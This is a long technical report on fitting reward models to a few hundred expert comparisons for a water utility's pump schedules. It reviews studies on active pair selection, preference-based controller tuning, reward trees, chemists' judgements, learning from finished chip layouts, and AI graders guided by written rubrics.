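The answers on pairs K and M are equally hard to predict, but only K is worth buying. On M, both models rate the schedules as equally good, so neither answer would favour one model over the other. A program that picked the pairs with the least predictable answers would rank M and K equally. Disagreement, a simpler measure based on how much the models' predictions vary, would also select K.

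Fitting many large reward models takes a lot of computing. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) instead train one network and track uncertainty along a few directions in which its parameters can vary. They can sample as many versions of the reward model as they need from this smaller space, and update after each answer without retraining from scratch.

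Spreading the pairs across situations matters because one thing the model hasn't learned can produce hundreds of high-scoring pairs. If the models' predictions differ on how long a reserve should last after an evening pump failure, all 60 pairs in a batch could concern evening pump failures, although ten answers might have been enough. The utility could sort its pairs into 12 types of situation and allow at most five from each in a batch of 60.

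### How much active selection has saved

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest saving in labels among recent studies. The researchers generated answers to each prompt with 30 language models, then used an uncertainty-aware reward model to choose two answers for judging. The resulting data matched or beat data from fixed selection rules with as little as one-sixth as many labels. A large language model made the judgements, so the study doesn't show that the saving holds with human raters.

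Zhou and Biyik reported that their method needed fewer comparisons than rival methods to learn simulated control tasks with simulated answers. When crowdworkers provided the labels, however, no version of active selection they tried beat choosing pairs at random. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used disagreement to select clips and also found random selection competitive in some cases. These last two results are more relevant to a utility because real people hesitate, misread plots and differ from one another in ways that simulated raters usually don't.

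The studies also conflict over which pairs to choose. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) recommends pairs whose predicted scores are close together, while the best methods in Melikidze and colleagues' tests selected pairs with a large predicted gap. Both studies used artificial judges. The 2024 paper acknowledges that it treated every pair as equally costly, although some are harder to judge.

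That omission matters with human raters. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) show in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that how often raters answer correctly depends on their ability and on the quality gap within the pair. If the scores in the earlier Bradley–Terry example differed by 0.4 instead of 1.8, a rater would pick the better schedule only 60% of the time instead of 86%. Close pairs produce much noisier answers for the same $36.

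Pairs with a wide gap in quality get reliable answers, but the reward model may already predict them. The best pairs to buy are those like K, where an engineer would probably find the choice easy but the reward models confidently disagree about which option the engineer will choose. Melikidze and colleagues could find wide gaps easily because their 30 language models varied greatly in size and ability. Schedules that come from one model and have all passed the same checks will usually be closer in quality.

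Sun, Shen and Ton suggest comparing answers to different prompts as another way to widen the gap. This works badly for pump schedules because differences in the weather between prompts would partly determine the engineer's judgement.

### When selection keeps returning to a dispute

Active selection tends to pick pairs on which experts disagree, although in principle the second term of the formula prevents this. If half the engineers prefer P and half prefer Q, every reward model should predict about 50%, as on pair M, and the expected gain should be zero.

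The reward models may not behave that way when there are few answers. Suppose the data contain six choices between fewer pump starts and a longer reserve, three from maintenance engineers and three from operations engineers. Programs often fit each reward model to a different random sample of the answers, so one sample may contain mostly maintenance engineers' choices and another mostly operations engineers' choices. The two models then make confident and opposite predictions, and the formula counts the engineers' disagreement as a gap in the models' knowledge.

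The program will request more comparisons of the same kind, and each answer will depend on who judges it. Many more answers would eventually bring the models to 50%, but the utility could use a large part of its 600 judgements getting there. Studies with simulated raters rarely expose this problem, because most give every rater the same reward function.

The utility can guard against it by recording who gave each answer and watching for subjects that keep coming up. If the models' predictions still differ after, say, 15 comparisons on a subject, two engineers from different groups should judge the same pair and explain their answers. If they disagree about priorities, the program should stop selecting pairs on that subject and the manager should decide.

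Choosing some pairs at random within each type of situation limits the damage if active selection fails for any other reason, and still includes rare emergencies. The following plan does this and collects more judgements in the early rounds, as *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* recommends. It leaves some for later rounds, when the language model will be proposing different schedules.

| Stage | Random pairs | Actively selected pairs | Hours | Cost |
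|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared set, six answers per pair | 20 | 0 | 30 | $3,600 |
| Round 1 | 240 | 0 | 60 | $7,200 |
| Round 2 | 60 | 120 | 45 | $5,400 |
| Round 3 | 40 | 80 | 30 | $3,600 |
| Round 4 | 20 | 40 | 15 | $1,800 |

The first round has no active selection because there is no reward model yet to guide it. From the second round on, the utility should record the reward model's predictions for the random pairs before training on the experts' answers. This gives a fair check of the model's progress without requiring more comparisons. The actively selected pairs can't give a fair check because the program chose them for being hard to predict.

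Liu and colleagues advise buyers to stop when more data no longer improves the reward model by some chosen amount, such as 0.3 points per million pairs. The utility can't measure a change that small, because with 60 random pairs, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The check can reveal that a reward model is failing badly, but it can't detect a slight improvement. If the predictions look poor after the third round, the last 15 hours are probably better spent on second opinions about the answers the model got most wrong.

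## Fitting a reward model to a small set of expert judgements

Once the engineers have judged their 600 pairs, the utility must fit a reward model to the answers. The number of answers limits how complicated that model can be. A network with thousands of parameters can reproduce all 600 choices and still predict new ones no better than chance. A very simple model won't memorise the answers, but it may fail to capture what the engineers care about. Researchers have built rewards from as few as 49 comparisons, from several thousand, and from finished expert work with no comparisons.

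### Tens of comparisons: tuning a controller

Many plants use model predictive control (MPC). At each time step, a program predicts how the plant will respond over the next few steps, calculates the best sequence of actions and carries out the first one. The best sequence depends on settings such as how far ahead the program looks and how heavily it penalises abrupt changes. Engineers usually find these settings by trial and error. In *Preference-based MPC calibration* (Zhu, Bemporad and Piga, 2020), an algorithm called GLISp proposed the settings and a person compared the results.

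GLISp fits a surrogate, which is a formula that stands in for the person's unwritten standard. If θ is a list of settings and the program has already tested θ₁ to θ_N, the surrogate is

Ĵ(θ) = Σ βₖ φ(ε dₖ), where dₖ is the squared distance from θ to θₖ.

The function φ is a bump centred on a tested setting, for example φ(u) = 1 / (1 + u²). The number ε sets the width of the bumps, and each βₖ sets the height of one bump and whether it points up or down. Lower values of Ĵ are better, so Ĵ works like a reward model with the sign reversed.

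For every comparison, the fit tries to satisfy

Ĵ(preferred) ≤ Ĵ(other) − σ + slack,

where σ is a small margin. If the person calls two results equal, their values should differ by no more than σ. The program chooses the β values that minimise the total slack plus (λ/2) Σ βₖ², so it can tolerate a contradictory answer at a price. The Bradley–Terry loss always rewards a wider gap between the scores, but here a pair stops affecting the slack once the gap reaches the margin.

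Suppose the utility is tuning the tank level at which a pump starts, between 3 and 6 metres, and an engineer prefers 4 metres to 5. With ε and σ both set to 1 and very little weight on the β² term, the fit gives β = −1 at 4 metres and +1 at 5 metres. The surrogate is then −0.5 at 4 metres and 0.5 at 5 metres. Its minimum is about −0.78, near 3.5 metres, so from this one comparison the model predicts that a starting level below 4 metres would be better still.

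That guess could easily be wrong, so GLISp doesn't simply test the lowest point of the surrogate. It picks the setting that minimises

a(θ) = Ĵ(θ) / ΔĴ − δ z(θ), where z(θ) = arctan(1 / Σ (1/dₖ²)).

ΔĴ is the range of the surrogate over the tested settings. The term z is zero at the tested settings and grows with distance from them, so δ determines how strongly the program favours unexplored settings. In the pump example, δ = 0.3 puts the next test at about 3.45 metres, while δ = 1 puts it at 3 metres, the edge of the allowed range.

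The person compares each new result only with the best one so far, so 50 tests need 49 comparisons. Zhu and colleagues used δ = 0.3 and spread the first ten tests across the range at random. Their first case was a simulated chemical reactor, in which the controller had to lower a reactant's concentration from 8.56 to 2 kgmol/m³ by adjusting the coolant temperature. The algorithm tuned three settings. For comparison, the researchers wrote a scoring formula after several attempts and ran an automatic optimiser on it for 50 tests. The controller tuned with the formula performed similarly to the one tuned from the person's comparisons.

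The second case was a simulated car overtaking a slower one, with five settings to tune. After 49 comparisons, the car drove satisfactorily. The researchers had tried and failed several times to write a scoring formula for this task, which is a fair argument for asking a person instead. However, the paper's first author made all the comparisons. She had relevant engineering knowledge, but she was testing her own team's procedure, and no independent engineer judged the result.

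So few comparisons can be enough because the search covers only three to five numbers, whereas a grid of hourly speeds for four pumps over 24 hours has 96. The utility could still use GLISp to tune a simple operating rule with parameters such as a starting level, a stopping level, a price above which the pumps wait and a minimum idle time between starts. With the timings assumed earlier for studying and comparing schedules, 50 tests would take one engineer about seven and a half hours.

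### Asking whether a setting is usable

The best of 50 settings can still be unsafe, and a comparison doesn't reveal that. Zhu, Piga and Bemporad (2021), in *C-GLISp*, added two yes-or-no questions about each test: is the result feasible, and is it satisfactory? The algorithm estimates the chance that an untested setting x is feasible from the answers nearby:

Ĝ(x) = Σ νᵢ(x) Gᵢ.

Gᵢ is 1 if the person called test i feasible and 0 otherwise. The weights νᵢ add up to one and are largest for the tests closest to x. A second estimate, Ŝ, does the same for satisfaction. The algorithm then chooses the next test by minimising

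a(x) = f̂(x) / Δf̂ − δ_E z(x) + δ_G (1 − Ĝ(x)) + δ_S (1 − Ŝ(x)),

where f̂ is the surrogate fitted to the comparisons. The last two terms steer the search away from settings that will probably fail. If Ĝ or Ŝ predicts the known answers badly when the program leaves them out one at a time, the program reduces that term's weight. Otherwise a few unlucky early tests could rule out a good region. This version also explores far from the current best setting at first, and less so as the tests run out.

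The researchers measured the benefit on mathematical test problems with a programmed judge. On the hardest problem, C-GLISp's final answer was feasible in 96 of 100 runs, compared with 66 for GLISp. However, its extra caution kept C-GLISp from ever coming within 5% of the true optimum, which GLISp did in 28 runs. On the driving task, with the first author again as the judge, C-GLISp found a feasible and satisfactory controller in 50 simulations.

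One of her reasons for calling a controller infeasible was that its calculations took longer than its time step. A program can check this without an expert. At the utility, the simulator would likewise check feasibility, and the engineer's answer to "Would you accept this schedule in service?" would be the satisfaction label.

### Hundreds of comparisons: reward trees

With a few hundred comparisons, a model can use more measurements and remain readable. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, tested this on a simulated fast jet. Their reward model is a tree of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the altitude is below 50. Each path ends at a leaf, which gives a reward for that moment of the flight. A flight's score is the sum of these rewards.

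The program builds the tree in four stages:

1. It gives every flight an overall score by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons.
2. It sets each leaf's reward to the average score per time step of the flights that pass through it, weighted by the time each flight spends there.
3. It adds the question that leaves the fewest comparisons wrongly predicted, and repeats this until no question helps or the tree has 100 leaves.
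4. It removes questions that don't improve the predictions enough to justify their extra leaves.

Suppose the second stage uses two 24-hour pump schedules with overall scores of −12 and +12, which is −0.5 and +0.5 an hour. The first keeps the tank below 3.5 metres for six hours and the second for two. The leaf for "tank below 3.5 metres" then gets (6 × −0.5 + 2 × 0.5) / 8 = −0.25 an hour. This method is crude because a harmless hour in a bad schedule also counts against its leaf. With many schedules, much of that error should average out.

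Bewley and colleagues used a program, rather than pilots, to make the comparisons. They wrote a reward formula for each of three tasks, and the program chose whichever flight scored higher. They did consult aerospace engineers when choosing the 30 measurements available to the tree. Each main run used 1,000 comparisons and 200 simulated flights, and the program refitted the tree after every flight.

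The researchers compared trees with neural networks by how much performance each one lost. A loss of 0% means performing as well as a system trained directly on the true formula, 100% means performing no better than random control, and a negative loss means performing better than the system trained on the true formula.

| Task | Median loss with a tree | Median loss with a network |
|---|---|---|
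| Joining and holding another aircraft's flight path | 12% | 0% |
| Chasing an aircraft that flies erratically | 4% | −3% |
| Approaching a runway | 5% | 1.4% |

The networks were better on all three tasks, but the trees are far easier to inspect. The best tree for the chase has 17 leaves. It contains the rule that flying below an altitude of 50 is bad, and the system trained on it broke that rule in only 8 of 500 flights. The researchers could trace the rule to 49 comparisons, and the judge had preferred the flight that stayed higher in all of them. They could also see the tree's faults. It did not capture the ideal following distance of 20, since its lowest distance threshold was 43.3, and one leaf was based on a single moment of one flight.

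Performance did not drop much when the researchers cut the number of comparisons to 250, a quarter of the original. It also held up until about 20% of the judge's answers were wrong. The error rate estimated earlier for single experts, about 18%, is just below that, but the simulated errors were random rather than the result of shared habits.

### Thousands of comparisons: the Novartis chemists

The largest of these cases with real experts concerns molecules rather than operational policies. For *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) collected more than 5,000 comparisons from 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis over several months. They asked each chemist which of two molecules they would follow up early in a search for a new drug, and kept the question vague so that the chemists would answer quickly and from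 intuition.

The researchers first ran two trial rounds with 9 and 14 chemists. Each chemist judged the same 200 pairs, plus 20 repeats with the order and screen position shuffled. Fleiss' kappa between chemists was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. Cohen's kappa between a chemist's first and second answers was about 0.6 in both rounds. The chemists agreed with themselves more than with each other, so random slips probably don't explain all the disagreement. The researchers still considered the agreement good enough to treat all 35 chemists as a single judge, and gave each later pair to only one of them.

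During the trial rounds, chemists also complained that some pairs offered a choice of "plague *vs*. cholera" because both molecules had a known toxic feature. The researchers added a filter to remove such molecules before the second round, much as the utility's simulator removes unsafe schedules.

The reward model is a neural network that scores one molecule at a time. Its inputs are 2,048 numbers that count structural features, plus a list of calculated chemical properties. The Bradley–Terry model turns the scores into predicted choices. Training minimises

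L = − Σ log P(the chemist's choice) + λ |s|²,

where s is the list of scores and λ is about one in a million. The second term keeps the scores centred on zero, which the comparisons alone can't do.

Choung and colleagues measured the predictions by AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher probability of "first molecule preferred" to a random pair where the chemist chose the first than to a random pair where the chemist chose the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. In cross-validation, which tests a model on answers held out of its training, AUROC rose from 0.60 with 1,000 pairs to just over 0.74 with 5,000. It had not levelled off, and the researchers suggest that more data would have raised it further.

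Their other test, on pairs from the trial rounds, which they never used for training, is less encouraging. AUROC rose for the first three batches and then stayed near 0.75. They suggest that the small number of trial pairs may explain this. But the trial pairs stayed the same throughout, while the cross-validation pairs changed with every batch because the program chose later pairs for their uncertainty. So it is unclear how much another 5,000 comparisons would have helped.

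The learned scores correlated at no more than 0.4 with any standard chemical measure the researchers tried. They conclude that the model captured something not reflected in those measures, although noise would also lower the correlation. The scores also separated approved drugs from randomly sampled computer-generated molecules much better than a common drug-likeness formula did, which is stronger evidence. Part of this difference arose because the drugs were generally larger.

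The researchers used the reward model to guide a program that generates new molecules. They found it useful to stop optimising when scores neared +9 or −9, the approximate limits of the range in the data. Past that point, the program produced odd and even invalid molecules, which the researchers attribute to over-optimisation in regions where the reward model had no training examples.

At 15 minutes a pair, 5,000 comparisons would take the utility's engineers 1,250 hours, nearly seven times the hours they have available. If their reward model learned at the same rate as the chemists' model, it would be little better than guessing after 600 pairs. It should do better with perhaps 20 well-chosen measurements instead of more than 2,000, because it would have far less to learn.

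### No comparisons: learning from finished expert work

Organisations often have plenty of finished expert work even when their experts have no time to make comparisons. MAGE, described earlier, turned chip designers' standards into written scores. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) instead learned a reward from finished chip layouts. It used 50 layouts for each of two training chips, all made with a human expert's help.

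A finished layout doesn't show the order in which the expert placed the blocks, so the researchers assumed one. They then treated each layout as a series of steps in which the expert sees the blocks already on the chip and chooses a position for the next one. They learned a reward from these steps in two ways.

The first method turns the steps into comparisons. It pairs the expert's position with a random legal one, records the expert's as preferred, and fits a reward model with the usual logistic loss. Nobody actually made these choices. The second method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward under which the expert's whole sequence of moves would be a good plan. It learns a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, which includes the value of everything that follows, and then recovers the reward for that single step:

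r(s, a, s′) = Q(s, a) − γ V(s′), where V(s′) = log Σ exp Q(s′, a′).

Here s′ is the layout after the move, γ discounts later rewards, and the sum covers every action a′ available next.

To test the rewards, the researchers mixed each expert move with several random ones and counted how often the expert's move scored highest.

| Chip | Reward from made-up comparisons | Reward from whole sequences | Random model |
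|---|---|---|---|
| First training chip | 99% | 77% | 2% |
| Second training chip | 100% | 78% | 4% |
| New chip, similar to the first | 99% | 64% | 7% |
| New chip, unlike the second | 9% | 38% | 9% |

The reward learned from made-up comparisons was nearly perfect on familiar chips but useless on the unfamiliar one. This is probably because a random position is usually obviously bad, so the model can judge these comparisons correctly without learning why an expert's position is good.

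Chen and colleagues then used each reward to train a system that places blocks. On the second training chip, timing violations totalled about 150,000 nanoseconds with the first reward, 170,000 with the second, 130,000 for the expert, and 320,000 for a system with the same network trained only to shorten the wiring. Across seven new chips, the reward from whole sequences ranked best of five methods on five of six measures.

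However, a reward that rarely recognises expert moves can still produce good layouts. On the chip where the first reward scored only 9%, the system trained on it had the smallest worst-case timing violation of all five methods, at 22 nanoseconds against 48 for the other reward. Similarly, on two of the jet study's three tasks, trees predicted the judge's choices more accurately than networks did but produced slightly worse flying. The utility therefore shouldn't choose a reward model only by how well it predicts choices.

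The utility could treat its archive in the same way, by splitting each past schedule into hourly decisions and pairing them with random alternatives. A year's archive would give 365 schedules without taking any of the engineers' time. But a reward learned from it would favour whatever the engineers usually do, including their habit of keeping the tanks full.

### Choosing a model for 600 comparisons

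| Case | Judgements | What the model receives | Can an engineer read it? | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLISp and C-GLISp | 49 comparisons, plus 100 yes-or-no answers for C-GLISp | 3 to 5 controller settings | The settings, but not the reasons | Each paper's first author |
| Bewley and colleagues | 1,000 comparisons, or 250 in one test | 30 measurements at each moment | Yes, as about 20 leaves | Programs |
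| Choung and colleagues | More than 5,000 comparisons | 2,048 counts and a list of properties | No | 35 chemists |
| Chen and colleagues | 50 layouts for each training chip | A partial layout and a proposed position | No | Nobody; an expert helped make the layouts |

The utility's 600 comparisons fall in the range where the trees worked. A weighted sum of measured results, like the one fitted to answers about heart transplants, is simpler still, but it can't represent a threshold such as the three hours of reserve that the night crew needs. It values an extra hour equally whether the reserve lasts two hours or seven. A tree can represent the threshold with one question, "Does the reserve last at least three hours?"

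The utility can fit both and compare them on pairs held out of training. With only 60 random pairs, the test often won't show which is better. In that case the utility should use the tree, because the engineers can read it and object to any rule that looks wrong. Their review takes about an hour and needs no new comparisons.

Another way to save data is to avoid learning what a formula already gives. *Personalized Optimization with User's Feedback* (Simonetto, Dall'Anese et al., 2019) maximises V(x; t) + U(x), where V is a known engineering value that can change with time t, and U is a person's satisfaction. Only U has to be learned. The paper models U with a Gaussian process, which predicts a value for every x and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. The method needs numerical feedback, such as a driver's stress level from a sensor in the seat, but separating V from U could also work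 with comparisons, provided the engineers don't see the energy bills when they compare policies.

### Starting from a pretrained reward model

A pretrained reward model is one that somebody has already fitted to other judgements. The utility would start from its parameters θ₀ and continue training on the engineers' comparisons, for example by minimising

L(θ) + η |θ − θ₀|²,

where L is the usual loss on the comparisons and η sets the penalty for moving away from the starting point. With a large η, the engineers' answers barely change the model. With a small one, the model can forget what it learned before and memorise the 600 answers.

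Earlier judgements help only if they resemble the new ones. A chat assistant's reward model can process a schedule written as text, but it was trained on the helpfulness of answers, not on tank levels. Choung and colleagues published their trained models and the anonymised answers, which would be a reasonable starting point for another drug company but no use to a water utility. The useful range can be narrow. Chen and colleagues reused their chip rewards without further training, and the accuracy of one fell from 99% on a similar chip to no better than chance on a different one.

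The utility could produce its own pretraining data by having a program rank thousands of pairs of simulated schedules, first by tank level and then by cost, as HERON did for traffic lights. The engineers' comparisons would then only have to correct that ranking. None of the four cases tested this approach. Before any further training, the utility can easily check how often the starting model predicts the majority choice on the 20 shared pairs. Random guessing would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time. If the starting model gets 11, the utility should probably train from scratch.

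Pretraining can also teach a model how the system behaves before it learns what people want. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained part of their reward model to predict a simulated robot's state after each action. This needs no human judgements, so the model can learn from every movement the robot makes. A small final layer then learns the preferences.

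The researchers used programmed judges for all the answers and measured results as a share of what a system trained on the true reward would earn. On three walking and running tasks with 50 answers, the better of their two versions reached 66%, 65% and 70%, while the method they built on reached 21%, 38% and 35%. With 500 answers, that older method reached 74%, 56% and 86%. The paper's claim that 50 answers can replace 500 is therefore roughly right for these tasks, but one of the two versions failed completely on two object-handling tasks.

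This approach suits a water network because a simulator can produce thousands of runs overnight. The model could learn from those runs how pump speeds affect tank levels, and would then need the 600 comparisons only to learn which levels the engineers prefer.

### Real and simulated raters

Researchers use programmed judges so that they can repeat an experiment hundreds of times and measure exactly how far the learned reward falls short of the true one, which they wrote themselves. Bewley and colleagues point out that most of their measures would be undefined with real pilots, whose true reward nobody knows.

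But a programmed judge makes the problem easier than it would be for the utility. The formulas in the jet study used only measurements that were also available to the tree, so a perfect reward model was possible in principle. An engineer may reject a schedule because of a bad bearing that appears in none of the measurements, and the model would have to treat that answer as noise or attribute it to something else. A programmed judge also never complains about the questions, whereas the chemists did, and their complaints led the researchers to change their filters. The utility will therefore probably need more than 250 comparisons to fit a reward tree.

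The cases with real judges each differ from the utility's problem in some way. The chemists were practising experts, but they judged molecules. The chip layouts came from expert work, but nobody compared them. The comparisons of controllers in the GLISp and C-GLISp studies are closest to the utility's problem, but a researcher made them. None of the four cases used practising engineers' comparisons of operational policies to train the system that produces those policies.

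The utility could run a small test before committing the full 180 hours. One engineer could spend a day tuning the simple pump rule with GLISp, and a colleague who took no part in the tuning could then compare the tuned rule with the current one without knowing which is which. The test would cost about $900 in engineering time and would show whether the colleague can tell the two rules apart and, if so, which one they prefer.

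## Extending expert judgement with AI graders and written rubrics

Six hundred comparisons are enough for a small tree of questions but not much more, and the engineers have no time to compare any others. An AI grader is a language model that scores or compares candidates in place of a person, usually by following a rubric (a written list of criteria). It can compare two schedules in seconds, so if its answers are close enough to an engineer's, the utility can add thousands of labelled pairs to its 600.

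### Turning reasons into a rubric

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, set out a procedure for improving search queries in finance. Experts grade about 100 examples and explain each grade. The researchers turn the explanations into a rubric, check a language model's rubric scores against experts' grades that they held back, and only then train on the scores. The utility could do much the same with comparisons it already plans to collect:

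1. In the first round, the engineers judge 240 random pairs and give a reason for each choice.
2. Two engineers sort the reasons from 120 of these pairs and write a rubric from them.
3. A programmer runs the AI grader on the same 120 pairs, and the engineers reword any criterion that it misapplies.
4. The grader judges the other 120 pairs once, as a test.
5. If it passes, it labels several thousand new pairs.
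6. The engineers judge a random sample of the new pairs without seeing the grader's answers.

Bansal and colleagues have the grader give each criterion c a score s_c of 0, 1 or 2, and combine the scores with fixed weights w_c that add up to one:

R = Σ w_c s_c / 2.

An invented rubric for pump schedules might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery after a fault | 0.4 | Reserve runs out before the crew could restart a pump | Less than an hour to spare | An hour or more to spare |
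| Pump wear | 0.2 | Strains a pump that the maintenance log lists as poor | No such strain, but more than eight starts | Neither |
| Hand-over | 0.2 | Three or more switches near a shift change | One or two | None |
| Cost | 0.2 | Over $100 above the cheapest safe schedule | $50 to $100 above | Less than $50 above |

On the completed form shown earlier, schedule P had a two-hour reserve when the crew needed three, so it gets 0 for recovery. It gets 2 for everything else, which brings its total to 0.6. Schedule Q gets 2 for recovery and 1 for everything else, so it wins with a total of 0.7, which matches the engineer's choice. In the earlier variant with reserves of five and eight hours, both schedules get 2 for recovery and P wins by 1.0 to 0.7, whereas the simple weighted count wrongly ranked Q higher.

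A program could fill in most of this table without a language model, but not pump wear, which requires reading the maintenance log and recognising that "bearing noisy, go easy" means poor condition. Criteria like this are the main reason to use an AI grader.

Partial credit also helps training. Bansal and colleagues used a common method that generates a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A group whose answers all get the same score teaches the system nothing. If each answer has a one in ten chance of passing a pass-or-fail test, all the answers in a group of eight will fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸). In their experiments, scores varied within 6.5% of groups with a pass-or-fail reward and within 44% with a blend of rubric scores and automatic measures. Search results improved by up to 6.7% on one measure. The experiments used general-knowledge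 questions and a general-purpose rubric, so they don't test how well the procedure captures financial experts' judgement.

The evidence favours having people write the rubric, although a language model would be quicker. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) cites an accuracy advantage of roughly 27 percentage points for human-written rubrics over model-written ones when the same grader applies both. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that one fixed list of generic criteria did worse than criteria written for each question, because the generic list missed particular requirements and common mistakes. A criterion such as "the schedule is robust" would probably have the same fault.

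Grading itself is cheap. In *Autorubric* (2026), a small language model trained on an AI grader's scores for tasks with about seven expert-checked, yes-or-no criteria each. Fifty training steps cost about $12 in grading, and the average score on 81 tasks kept out of training rose from 0.756 to 0.795. This gain is probably slightly overstated because the researchers used the same 81 tasks to pick the best of ten versions. The rubric score also doesn't measure what people thought of the answers.

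### What human labels added in Skywork-Reward-V2

The reward models that Liu and colleagues built for chat assistants give the clearest evidence on how to mix human and AI labels. The researchers gathered 40 million public preference pairs, nearly all containing text written by language models. Their annotators checked a small "gold" set, and language models labelled a larger "silver" set. The team then repeated a cycle eight times:

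1. Train a reward model on the silver pairs and test it on the gold ones.
2. For each gold pair, retrieve similar unlabelled pairs, and retrieve more of them where the reward model did badly.
3. Have several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar gold pairs and their human labels included in the prompt as examples.

In the second step, the program retrieves eight similar pairs if the reward model gives the human's choice a probability p of 50% or less. Otherwise, it retrieves 8(1 − p) pairs, rounded up, which is three pairs when p is 70%.

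A second stage used no further human work. The researchers trained another reward model on the human-checked pairs alone. They then used its predictions, those of the best first-stage model, and the language models' labels to decide which of the remaining pairs to keep. They kept about 26 million of the 40 million.

In an earlier version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model. In a smaller test, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples added another 0.9 points. Liu and colleagues also relabelled their gold pairs in four ways and counted how often the new labels matched the originals.

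| Who relabelled the pairs | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |

The last two rows don't show that the guided models judge better than people. The original labels came from annotators who could consult language models and search engines, which favours methods that use the same tools. The pairs also came mostly from general information requests and coding, not from specialist engineering. Even so, the utility can easily use the method in the third row. When the grader judges a pump failure at 18:00, its prompt can include the engineers' answers and reasons for the most similar pairs they have judged.

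### Correcting an AI grader's scores for a power grid

Tuning a grader beforehand won't catch every mistake, so experts can also correct its scores during training. In *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration*, Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried this on an operational policy for optimal power flow, the problem of choosing each generator's output and voltage so that the grid meets demand at the lowest cost without breaking its limits. Their controller makes these choices every hour for simulated networks with 30 and 118 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect.

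The simulator supplies a physical reward that falls with generating cost and with four kinds of violation: overloaded lines, voltages out of range, generators outside their reactive-power limits, and output that changes too fast. Some operating requirements exist only in words, and for these the researchers use the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. At regular intervals it receives the state of the grid, the controller's action and the outcome, along with written rules that put safety first. Its prompt takes it through a fixed order of steps: decide how safe the state is, find the main violation, check whether the action suits it, look at the recent trend, choose a band of scores and then a score. The training reward is

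r = β r_env + α Φ,

where r_env is the physical reward, Φ is the language model's score, and α and β are weights. Between gradings, the program reuses the latest score.

Three signs trigger an expert review: severe or repeated violations, a run of low scores, or a score that doesn't fit the physical outcome. The language model summarises the recent steps, and the expert can either change the current score or revise the rubric for later ones. The corrected score then goes into the reward. In Tu and colleagues' examples, the language model had underrated the severity of a badly overstressed state.

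| Network | Reward used in training | Limits broken | Average operating cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 buses | Physical only | 7.41% | 577 |
| 30 buses | With AI scores | 4.26% | 555 |
| 30 buses | With AI scores and expert corrections | 2.53% | 613 |
| 118 buses | Physical only | 9.61% | 212,000 |
| 118 buses | With AI scores | 9.33% | 142,000 |
| 118 buses | With AI scores and expert corrections | 8.29% | 178,000 |

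On the small network, AI scores and expert corrections together cut violations by two-thirds. Adding the corrections made operation about 10% more expensive than using AI scores alone on the small network, and 25% more expensive on the large one. Even the best controller isn't fit for service, because the small network has around 80 limits by this count, and a 2.53% violation rate means about two are broken in an average hour.

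The evidence for the method is thin. Tu and colleagues trained with one random seed and tested on ten simulated days. On the large network, AI scores alone improved the result by 0.28 points, far less than the standard deviation of over one point in each result. A heavier penalty on violations could also have produced the gains, since the simulator already measures every violation in the table, but the study includes no controller trained that way. The study also does not measure whether the controllers followed the requirements that exist only in words, which were the reason for using a language model.

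Tu and colleagues refer to human experts and domain experts, but don't say who they were, how many there were, what qualifications they had or how often they stepped in. The experts may have been grid operators or the researchers themselves. Readers therefore can't work out how many hours of expert time the improvement took.

### Replacing human preferences at a traffic junction

Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, used a language model instead of people to do all the labelling. A person wrote the goals once, for example to cut emissions with little or no loss of traffic flow. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from OpenAI, then compared pairs of short traffic scenes from one simulated junction. A program described each scene in words, giving the queues, the traffic density, the vehicles that had passed and the carbon they had emitted. The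 model assessed both scenes against each goal, compared them, and answered "first", "second" or "not sure". The researchers discarded the "not sure" answers, 44% of the total, and fitted Bradley–Terry reward models to the rest.

The resulting controller did better than controllers trained on traffic flow alone or emissions alone. It came close to one trained on a weighted sum of the two, with similar flow but higher emissions (about 65 grams a second, compared with 60). The researchers had to try nine settings and inspect the results to find the best weights for that sum.

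The researchers also tested whether the wording of an instruction could set the trade-off between directions. With instructions to treat both directions equally, the controller gave them almost equal flow. An instruction to prioritise north–south traffic because of buses raised that direction's share to 58%, and one to ensure high north–south flow because of possible emergency vehicles raised it to 77%. Written instructions are easier to use than a list of weights, but nobody could have predicted that "prioritise" would produce a 58% share. The researchers also trained a separate controller for each instruction, whereas Adam and Schmidtner's weight can be adjusted without retraining.

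Zhao and colleagues report that about 20,000 labels per run cost $0.10 to $0.20. This looks too low, because it allows only 50 to 100 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) for each comparison, and their sample description of a single scene is longer than that. But even at 100 times the price, the labels would cost no more than $20, while 20,000 comparisons by the utility's engineers would take 5,000 hours and cost $600,000.

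No traffic engineer judged any of the pairs. The study shows that a language model's preferences can steer a controller towards two measurable goals, though a formula did slightly better on them. It did not test whether those preferences match an engineer's on anything harder to measure.

### How closely language models match experts

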